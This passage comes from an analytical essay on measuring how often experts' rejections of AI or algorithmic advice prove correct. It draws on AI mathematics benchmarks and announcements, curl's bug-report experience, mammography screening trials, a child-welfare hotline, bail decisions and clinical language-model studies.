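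A hospital or court can also randomise whether decision-makers see the AI's advice. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for analysing such trials. In a lending trial, chance would give the groups with and without advice about the same number of applicants who would default. Nobody knows that number, but it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's, so they can work out whether the advice improved decisions. They can only estimate a range for how well the AI would do alone, but that range is narrower than either group's record would give, because each group may reveal outcomes that the other leaves hidden.

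### Conclusions that hold whatever the missing outcomes were

Economists call an answer partially identified when data and assumptions narrow it to a range without fixing it. Liu and colleagues (2026) ask what someone can still conclude when the people deciding may have used private information of any kind. They compare rules based on recorded facts, judging each rule by its accuracy for two groups of people and by how equally it treats them.

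Their method assumes that every unseen outcome would have favored the existing rule. In a simplified example that leaves out the two groups, a clinic has a rule of rejecting the AI's recommendation in one kind of case. Doctors ignored the rule in 60 cases out of 100, and the AI was right in 55 of those. If the AI was wrong in all 40 unseen cases, always rejecting would have been correct 45 times and always accepting 55 times. Any other assumption about the 40 makes accepting look even better, so the clinic can conclude that accepting is the more accurate rule without knowing how often the AI was right in those cases.

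Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the existing rule fails their test, there is a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, however the missing outcomes would have turned out. The proof requires some visible good and bad outcomes in every kind of case, so it can't cover outputs that experts always block. It also takes a lot of evidence for a rule to fail. In the clinic's case, the AI's known successes had to exceed half of all the cases, and a hospital that has checked 100 overrides out of 1,000 falls far short of that.

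The result also doesn't show that either rule would beat the clinic's doctors. They accepted the AI's recommendation 60 times and were right in 55 of those cases. They may also have been right all 40 times they refused it, if they noticed something about those patients that nobody wrote down.

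## AI results in mathematics and software, counted with their failures

When a mathematician rejects an AI's proof, others can still check it, so an override hides much less about whether the AI was right than it would in a hospital or a court. A computer can check some proofs, which takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute. It should therefore be easier in mathematics than in most fields to find out how often AI is right. But people announce their successes and keep their failures to themselves. Terence Tao made this point in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, and Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

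Some groups publish their failures, but they mostly count attempts, and the share of attempts that succeed is not the vindication rate. An AI often fails because it runs out of time or money, which leaves no answer for an expert to reject. Only some of the published records include answers that an expert read and judged wrong.

### Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, some central to their fields and some minor. Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, collects them on a website, which listed 652 as open in August 2026. Bloom lists a problem as open when he knows of no solution, but someone may already have published one. Overlooking this led to an embarrassing mistake.

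In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT about an Erdős problem that looked too easy to be open, and it pointed to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, of OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems. The solutions were correct but not new. Bloom called the announcement a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post.

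Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, made a similar mistake at Christmas. They posted what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model on its own. A few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. Barreto admitted he had made this mistake twice. By 4 January the pair had a solution to a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier one.

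The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven started *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a log of attempts, mostly by GPT-5.2 Pro, to solve math problems. "Solved" in the log means only that the model presented something as a solution. Reviewers then add labels such as "incorrect", "known" for a result already in the literature, or "technicality" for an answer that fits the wording of a problem but not its intent. Tao (2026) wrote in January, based on the log, that the true success rate on Erdős problems was only one or two percent, with most of the successes on easy problems.

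With 600 open problems, that rate gives between six and twelve solutions. Someone could announce one a week for two months while about 590 problems stayed open. The log is also not quite complete, because outsiders can contribute attempts and don't have to report their failures.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) describes how a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Gemini checked its own answers and discarded most of them. Mathematicians could give a clear grade to 200 of the rest. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nine of those 13 were already in the literature, leaving four new solutions.

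Of the graded answers, 32% were technically correct. Of the 700 problems, about 2% received answers that were correct and meaningful, and 0.6% received answers that were also new. A press release could accurately report any of these figures as the success rate.

Experts rejected the 137 flawed answers, which had already passed Gemini's own check. A mathematician who read only the four successes would not know that the graders had received more than 30 times as many flawed answers from the same process.

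Another DeepMind team, Tsoukalas and colleagues, used a program that searches for formal proofs, which a computer can check. It resolved nine of 353 statements, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that these nine belonged to seven problems, because some were parts or variants of the same one. Only four problems were unambiguously resolved. The computer could check the proofs, but not whether each statement matched the intended problem. In one of the three unclear cases, the answer depended on which meaning of "density" Erdős had in mind.

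### Sixty-eight conjectures fixed in advance

Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom built a test that avoids much of this. Bloom chose the open Erdős problems that seemed most interesting and difficult, each one worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. The test has 68 conjectures from 65 problems. Each conjecture is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify a proof, and the AI must prove or disprove it. Every system gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours of working time.

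Five systems attempted the conjectures. A version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released resolved two, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

With only two successes, both would have gone to the same system about one time in five even if all five systems had been equally good. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore made extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra. These were less systematic and often had bigger budgets, but they give a better idea of how much luck was involved. The table includes the original run.

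| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Problem 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Problem 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Problem 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 | – |

GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so luck had little to do with those results. It failed every attempt at most of the conjectures on the list. An average success rate of a few percent therefore describes its performance on hardly any individual conjecture, just as no single accuracy figure described Claudico's poker play.

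Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two have this property, and the largest of the first n is 2^(n−1). In 1931, Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers could be smaller than this by at most a constant factor. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture during the official run. This was probably the most historic result of the run, but it doesn't count towards the score. OpenAI had not published the model's prices, so the software charged it at an older model's rates. At the real prices, the solution cost $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it because the limit was $300.

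A list of successes also makes solutions look cheaper than they are. The two official solutions cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. When OpenAI announced ten new results on 1 August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each solution and remarked that there was no information on how many problems had used up the same sum without being solved. On his reading, if one attempt in 20 worked, each success would have cost $40,000 with the failures included.

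An AI can also do good mathematics and still score low on this test, because it has to write its proof in Lean as well as find it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an 18-page proof grew to 1.2 million lines of Lean. Most of the extra length came from deriving a known result that Lean's library lacked.

A failure may also be temporary. On 1 September, Epoch AI judged that AI breakthroughs on such problems were "real but still fairly uncommon". By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release from OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 17 do not count as a new score, because outsiders don't know how many attempts they took or on what budget. But at least some of the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra had repeatedly failed on were solved within two months.

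### First Proof and its referees

Most proofs are still written in ordinary language, so somebody has to read them to check them. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians started First Proof by posting ten problems from their own research whose proofs they had not published. The public had a week to try them with AI. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that a model would produce a confident-sounding solution 90% of the time. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, looked over many of the circulating answers and found them largely bogus, though a few seemed possibly correct.

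The organisers did not grade that round. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, they found some answers nearly impossible to check and often could not tell how much a human had helped. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that they treated the round as an experiment and designed the next one as a formal benchmark.

For that round, which ended in June, they ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems. This produced 39 submissions instead of 40 because a technical failure left one system without an answer to one problem. Two or three referees from a pool of thirty read each submission without knowing which system had written it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

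Seven out of ten is a much better result than two out of 68, but the test was easier. Every problem had a known, fairly short proof, and a problem counted as solved if any of the four systems passed, so no single system necessarily solved seven. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with six or seven answers that were basically right.

ProofCouncil, one of the four, passed review on six problems. Referees rejected its answers to two others, and it gave no answer to a ninth because an OpenAI connection repeatedly failed. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the paper about the system, compares results on these nine of the ten problems. The system's success rate is 60% of all ten problems, 67% of the nine compared, or 75% of the eight of those nine that it answered. A simpler system, which asked GPT-5.5 Pro once per problem for about $12, passed review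 on four of the nine.

The third round came out on 14 October, with five systems and ten new problems. Referees could now give a wrong proof a negative score for correctness, while a blank or an admitted partial result got zero. This change is sensible because earlier counts of solved problems treated giving up the same as presenting a false proof, although a false proof takes up hours of a referee's time. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the last two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

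### How famous proofs and low rates fit together

The successes of 2026 are real. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős proposed in 1946 that, among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than n. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to a leading journal.

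On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

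All of this is compatible with a low success rate, because the number of successes also depends on the number of attempts. In the spring, Tao described AI's results in mathematics as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI's release of 6 October was far larger than any before it, and this time the company said roughly how many problems it had tried. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 results count as full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The full solutions cover about 6% of the 4,000 problems.

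The 372 problems include 90 of the 500 that one AI-made ranking places highest among all open problems in mathematics. A 9% success rate on problems this hard is hardly a failure. Comparing it with Tao's one or two percent wouldn't measure progress, because the two lists of problems differ. Leech and colleagues mention a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the fall to 9% surely doesn't mean the model became five times worse.

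OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Readers can therefore work out the overall success rate but not where the model is weak, and knowing its weaknesses matters more to a mathematician deciding whether to trust it on a particular kind of problem.

Even the count of 4,000 doesn't cover everything in the release. Most results came from a single prompt and took an average of about three hours of computing each. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line of the prompt telling the model that it was meant to solve the problem even if the problem was open. The most celebrated result, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, was probably the least typical. It was an exception to this procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more computing.

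The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). All three withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs at the time. For the others, a low error count after a few days is only mildly reassuring, because many of the papers ran to over 100 pages and few people can have read them closely.

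The most famous results of 2026 were also not vindications. Mathematicians had generally believed the unit distance conjecture, so a counterexample was surprising. But OpenAI published it together with a paper in which nine leading mathematicians discussed the proof and vouched for it. They had believed the conjecture too, but accepted the proof once they had read it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that mathematicians were shocked that somebody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but not surprised that it was true, since they had assumed so for decades.

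These results show that AI can solve problems that defeated experts for generations, but not that experts wrongly reject AI proofs. If anything, they suggest that mathematicians quickly give up a mistaken belief when they have a proof they can check.

### Reports of security flaws

Software projects have to judge AI outputs they never asked for. From 2019, the project behind curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, paid people who reported security flaws in the program. A volunteer or developer has to read each report and decide whether the flaw is real.

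Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. He blamed a flood of poor reports, many of them written by AI, and stopped the bug-bounty payments at the end of January 2026.

These percentages cover all reports, so they aren't the success rate of AI-written ones. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI "slop". If a fifth were worthless and the rest were as good as before, the share of genuine reports would have fallen only from 15% to 12%. The actual fall was larger, so either the other reports got worse too or more of them came from AI than Stenberg could tell.

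curl also received some of its most useful reports that year from people using AI. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the developers a long list of possible flaws he had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. Most were for ordinary bugs, not security holes. But a maintainer who ignored everything that came from AI because of the slop would have missed all of them. Who sent a report and whether they had checked it first mattered more than whether they had used AI.

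Many reports have no verdict yet. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws in the ledger that developers had fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to them.

About 4% of the total had a fix, but this is not a success rate, because a genuine flaw can wait months for a busy volunteer, and other reports may be duplicates or mistakes. If all 217 fixed flaws were genuine, the share of genuine flaws in the ledger could be anywhere from 4% to 100%, for the same reason that 100 checks of 1,000 overrides left such a wide range. Most of the 4,866 are unsettled, though the ledger's admirers will tend to count them as discoveries and its critics as noise.

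### From success rates to vindication rates

An AI system's success rate affects its vindication rate. A judgement that works well against a weak system leads to more mistaken rejections once the system improves, as with the poker professionals' distrust of huge bets. An expert who got into the habit of rejecting AI proofs in 2025 may therefore need to reconsider it, even if it was a good habit then.

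Working out how many more would require the expert's own error rates and the share of *answers* that are right, which a success rate per attempt doesn't provide. FrontierMath Erdős and Tsoukalas and colleagues' formal proofs can't supply the expert's error rates, because a computer does the checking and no expert rejects anything. OpenAI's count of 4,000 problems doesn't include the outcomes for the other 3,600 or so, where the attempts may have ended in wrong proofs or none at all.

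The rejected outputs include Feng and colleagues' 137 flawed answers, the entries labelled "incorrect" in Ivanisvili and Seven's log, the proofs that First Proof's referees turned down and the reports that curl's developers dismissed. Most were probably rejected for ordinary errors, such as a gap in an argument or a reported flaw that doesn't exist. To measure how often surprising outputs prove right, someone would have to pick out the rejected answers that were also strange, then have other people re-examine them without knowing the first verdict.

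First Proof comes closest to this, because several referees read every submission. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the second round's reports to test software that looks for errors in proofs. It excludes one of the four systems, whose proofs contained many errors each, and then keeps only the proofs on which the referees agreed. Of the 39 proofs, 16 remained, 13 flawed and three correct.

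Three out of 16 would be a poor estimate of how well the AI systems did, because the proofs were not chosen to measure that. Without the dropped system there were 29 or 30 submissions, so the referees must have disagreed on the 13 or 14 left out, nearly half. Some may have differed only over how serious a flaw was. Still, the referees were specialists reading complete written arguments, and when one rejected a proof, the others often disagreed.

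## Studies that followed up experts' overrides

A computer's warning that a radiologist dismisses is rarely re-examined, unlike a proof that a referee rejects. Several research groups have still learned something about how often experts were right to reject an algorithm's advice. The older studies cover systems that score people or scans for risk, and the newest cover language models in medicine.

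### Breast scans that radiologists read as normal

Sweden invites women to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every two years from the age of 40. At Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists read each one. If either finds it suspicious, two radiologists discuss whether to call the woman back for tests. The other women get a normal result, although a few of them have cancer.

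Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, looked for cancers that radiologists might have missed. They used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which finds many tumours that mammograms miss. In their trial, ScreenTrustMRI, an AI tool scored the mammograms of 59,354 women, and 4,103 of them had a very high score but a normal result from the radiologists. The team invited 3,821 of these women, and 1,315 accepted. The team randomly assigned 663 to have an MRI scan and 652 to go without. Of the women assigned to MRI, 559 had the scan, and biopsies confirmed cancer in 36 of them.

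That is 6.4%, or about one woman in 16, with a margin of error from 4.7% to 8.8%. An earlier Dutch trial offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hard to read, and found cancer in only 1.65% of scans. So the AI score seems to have been a good way to choose whom to scan, though the trials took place in different countries and Salim and colleagues had no comparison group of women with extremely dense breasts.

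The 6.4% is how often women had cancer when the radiologists had called their mammograms normal and the AI score was high. It isn't quite the rate at which the AI was proved right over the radiologists, because they had judged the mammogram and not the AI's score. The score also combines more than signs of a tumour. It averages three ratings: the woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years, how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and visible signs of cancer. In 16 of the 36 women with cancer, one of the first two ratings was higher than the rating for visible signs, so a radiologist who saw nothing on those mammograms may have read them correctly. Salim and colleagues thought that some of the 36 mammograms looked subtly suspicious in hindsight, and planned to have radiologists reread them.

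The result also depends on who took part. Only 34% of the invited women accepted, and Salim and colleagues suspect that volunteers may have had more cancer than average, for instance because cancer in the family had made them more aware of the risk. The random draw makes the scanned women fairly typical of the volunteers, but not necessarily of everyone with a high score. However, the count may also have missed some cancers, because 24 women had unclear findings that nobody had yet biopsied.

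In Germany, radiologists did see the AI's verdict and could reject it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists who used the AI software first read the scan without its help on suspicious areas. If they called a scan normal and the software rated it highly suspicious, a warning appeared with the suspicious region marked, and they had to accept or dismiss it. This is a very good way to record rejections, because the radiologist has committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

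Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings, accepted 1,077 and dismissed 1,156. The sites called back 541 of the women whose warnings were accepted and found 204 cancers, so about 19% of the accepted warnings led to a cancer diagnosis. When the study came out, nobody knew how many of the women whose warnings were dismissed had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say the dismissals may have spared women needless tests or may have been missed chances to catch cancer early, and they promised an answer after two to three years of follow-up.

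If the dismissed warnings were right as often as the accepted ones, they included about 219 cancers, more than the radiologists found by accepting warnings. If 1% were right, they included about 12. The first estimate is probably too high, because radiologists presumably accepted the more convincing warnings, but the published data aren't enough to tell by how much.

PRAIM has much better data on the opposite kind of override. In the group where radiologists used the software, it tagged 154,891 scans as normal. The radiologists sent 8,032 of these to a group discussion anyway, and the sites called back 1,905 women and found 20 cancers that the software would have missed. The software was right about the rest of the women called back, roughly 99% of them. Calling a woman back leads to a test, but dismissing a warning usually doesn't, so the data on dismissals suffers from selective labels.

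Another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, had an AI and two radiologists check the scans of 54,991 women, and a panel discussed any scan that at least one of them flagged. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, the AI flagged 1,886 scans that neither radiologist did. The panel called back 86 of those women, and 19 had cancer. Another 1,858 scans were flagged by just one radiologist and not by the AI. The panel called back 263 of those women, and nine had cancer. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* took the results to suggest that radiologists are less likely to trust an AI's reading, even though 22% of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled on a single radiologist's.

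Those two percentages are a little unfair to the radiologists. The panel acted on only about one in 22 of the AI's flags, and if it picked the most obvious ones, a high share would be expected to be cancers. It is fairer to count every flag. By that count, the AI's 1,886 flags led to 19 cancers being found and the single radiologists' 1,858 flags led to nine. The AI's flags still led to more cancers being found, with a third as many women called back, although these numbers are small. They also don't show how many cancers there were among the 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged and the panel did not call back.

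Some of the warnings that readers dismissed in PRAIM were probably correct. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in which the researchers already knew which scans showed cancer. Second readers missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. In 13 of those cases, the AI had read the scan first and marked the tumour correctly, but the second reader dismissed the mark. Most of the lesions were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres. The 13 cases show that experienced readers sometimes dismiss a correct mark, but they can't be used to estimate how many of PRAIM's dismissed warnings were correct, because the collection contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does.

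### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed false risk scores to child-protection staff, which made it possible to study whether they noticed. Doing this deliberately would have been unethical. The staff decide which calls to the county's child abuse and neglect hotline to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on county records. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or more, the screen also displayed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

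The fault made some database queries return zeros, so the software calculated some scores from wrong information. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to it, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data cover 11,802 calls on which staff had a real choice.

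Staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label and leave a call uninvestigated. They did so for 34% of all calls with the label and 43% of those that had it only because of an error.

Staff did better still with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated calls that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

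De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still look up the original records and had learned to do the job before the score existed. The result is therefore encouraging but fairly specific. The errors came from missing information that staff could find elsewhere, and staff might have found it harder to catch a bad score based on the right information.

The study also doesn't show how often overrides were right. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 mandatory labels were wrong. Staff would override 34 of the 100, including about nine of the wrong ones. Overriding 34 labels at random would catch about seven. The other 25 labels that staff overrode would be correct. Staff can spot bad labels better than chance and still mostly override good ones, because most labels are good.

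"Correct" here means only that the label matched the recalculated score. A properly calculated score can still be wrong about a child, and staff may have good reasons not to investigate a high-scoring call, such as a recent investigation of the same family. The county's decisions to open cases provide some evidence from outside the algorithm. When staff investigated a call that showed a score of 11 to 15 but should have scored higher, the county opened a case for the family more than half the time, compared with 15% for other calls in that range. But these outcomes exist only for calls that staff chose to investigate.

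### Bail judges and hiring managers

The hotline staff appear to have done better than people in earlier experiments. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed that work and found that people typically misjudge when and how to depart from an algorithm's advice. In one of the experiments, described in *Man and machine* (2026), participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than those who did not, but still did worse than the algorithm alone.

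The study by Angelova and colleagues suggests that most bail judges have the same trouble as participants in experiments, even though judges do this for a living and participants have little at stake and often no training. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Some of those overrides reflect a policy rather than a prediction. A judge may agree with the algorithm about who is riskiest but prefer to release more people. To separate such preferences from skill at predicting risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or get arrested again. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 11 such cases, the judge's choices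 added two cases. A lenient judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does would add none.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% of judges, those not in the 90%, did better than the algorithm.

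The 90% is the share of judges, not the share of overrides that were wrong, and each judge's figure is a net result that can include many good overrides. A wrong override is also hard to define in a single case. Defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or get arrested again than those released in line with it. But the overall rate of either was only around 16%, so most defendants released against advice probably did neither.

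The better judges were about as experienced as the others, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which is only weakly related to risk. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money when setting bail, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

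This is suggestive, but 10% of 62 judges is about six people, and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. *Man and machine* makes the same point about the small sample. The results also depend on the extrapolation from lenient judges, though Angelova and colleagues tried several versions of it and got similar answers.

There is less evidence from business. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires. That fits the bail result, but comparing managers doesn't show how rejected applicants would have performed. A manager with poor applicants to choose from might also both override more and hire worse people.

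Studies of doctors who departed from written guidelines, with no AI involved, give a more mixed picture. A 2021 study, which Angelova and colleagues also cite, found that many doctors who departed from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat did no better than random. Another study found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines about medication, perhaps because they know more, since experts presumably aren't careless when they depart from standard advice for their own families.

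### Doctors who turned down a language model's advice

The hotline and bail algorithms date from the 2010s and produced little more than a number and a recommendation. A language model can answer a question in full and cite sources, which gives an expert more to judge but also more that could mislead them.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 exam-style questions. After each answer, they saw the answer of CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. The questions had known answers, so no outcomes were missing.

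The physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% after seeing CORA's answer. The interesting cases are the 219 in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| | CORA right, physician wrong at first | Physician right at first, CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician gave up their own answer | 110 | 17 |
| Physician rejected CORA's answer | 61 | 31 |

CORA was right in 61 of the 92 rejections in the bottom row, or 66%. The vindication rate must also count cases in which the physician rejected a wrong answer from CORA in favour of a different wrong answer. Both were wrong at first in 44 cases. If the physician rejected CORA's answer in all 44, CORA was right in 61 of 136 rejections, or 45%. So the vindication rate was between 45% and 66%, which is very high.

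CORA's answers were right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored higher by copying CORA every time than they did by using their judgement. In the 219 cases, CORA was right 87% of the time when they gave up their own answer and 66% of the time when they kept it. They could tell CORA's better answers from its worse ones to some extent, but CORA was so much more accurate than they were that even the answers they doubted were usually right.

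Citations that seemed to support CORA's answer strongly influenced physicians, whether the answer was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians who thought a citation supported CORA took its answer 77% of the time, compared with 34% for those who saw no support. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought a citation supported CORA kept their own answer in only eight of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 for those who saw no support.

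These were multiple-choice questions from public collections. A physician seeing a patient can ask more questions or order a test, and might reject an answer for reasons that no exam question includes.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial with real patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. It included 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. The researchers randomly chose which officers had a language model built into their patient records. The model read the officer's notes during the consultation and raised a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful.

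A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. Officers had followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Because the 1,000 include cases in which officers followed the advice, 71.6% is not the share of overrides that were mistaken.

The panel's ratings of the advice itself are more useful here. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases but not in the other 82. The officers rejected the advice in 232 cases, so even if those included all 82, the panel approved at least 150 (about 65%) of the pieces of advice they rejected.

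Even so, the rejections may not have hurt anyone. An officer may have had a good reason that wasn't recorded in the notes, or the advice may have been appropriate but unnecessary. Across the whole trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the language model and 2.0% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and after adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, it slightly favoured the language model. The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but large effects in either direction look unlikely.

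An earlier review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, suggests that clinicians may also reject bad advice too rarely. It covers 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. The language model's guidance fitted local guidelines in 99% of cases, and clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Many of those notes may have needed no change, so the 62% is not a rejection rate. But reviewers also found 115 actively harmful recommendations, and 67 of them (58%) appeared in the final notes.

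### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What it followed | How it learned the truth | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salim and colleagues | 559 women with normal readings and very high AI scores | MRI and biopsy | Cancer in 6.4% | Two thirds of invited women declined |
| Eisemann and colleagues | 2,233 AI warnings to radiologists | Tests on women called back | 204 cancers from 1,077 accepted warnings | Fate of 1,156 dismissed warnings |
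| Diagnostic Imaging | 1,886 scans flagged only by AI | Tests on women called back | 19 cancers in 86 women | Fate of the other 1,800 |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 11,802 hotline calls | Recalculated scores | Staff overrode 34% of mandatory labels, 43% of wrong ones | A correct score can still be wrong about a child |
| Angelova and colleagues | 37,855 bail cases, 62 judges | Extrapolation from lenient judges | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm | No outcomes for detained defendants |
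| Chanda and colleagues | 736 answers by 46 physicians | Answer key | CORA right in 45% to about 66% of rejections | Exam questions, not patients |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 1,000 red alerts, 232 not followed | Expert panel | At least 65% of rejected advice was sound | The panel's opinion, not the patient's outcome |

Averaging the results would make no sense. Breast cancer is rare, so even a very good system can produce warnings that are right only one time in 16. CORA was right seven times in eight overall, so a high vindication rate was almost inevitable unless the physicians were extremely good at spotting its mistakes.

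The studies undermine the idea that experts' overrides are nearly always correct. Most of the bail judges would have done better to follow the algorithm's ranking, and the physicians rejected many good answers. The strongest evidence for overriding comes from the hotline, where staff had access to information the algorithm had lost. A minority of judges also seem to have used information their algorithm never had.

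### Risk scores are not strange ideas

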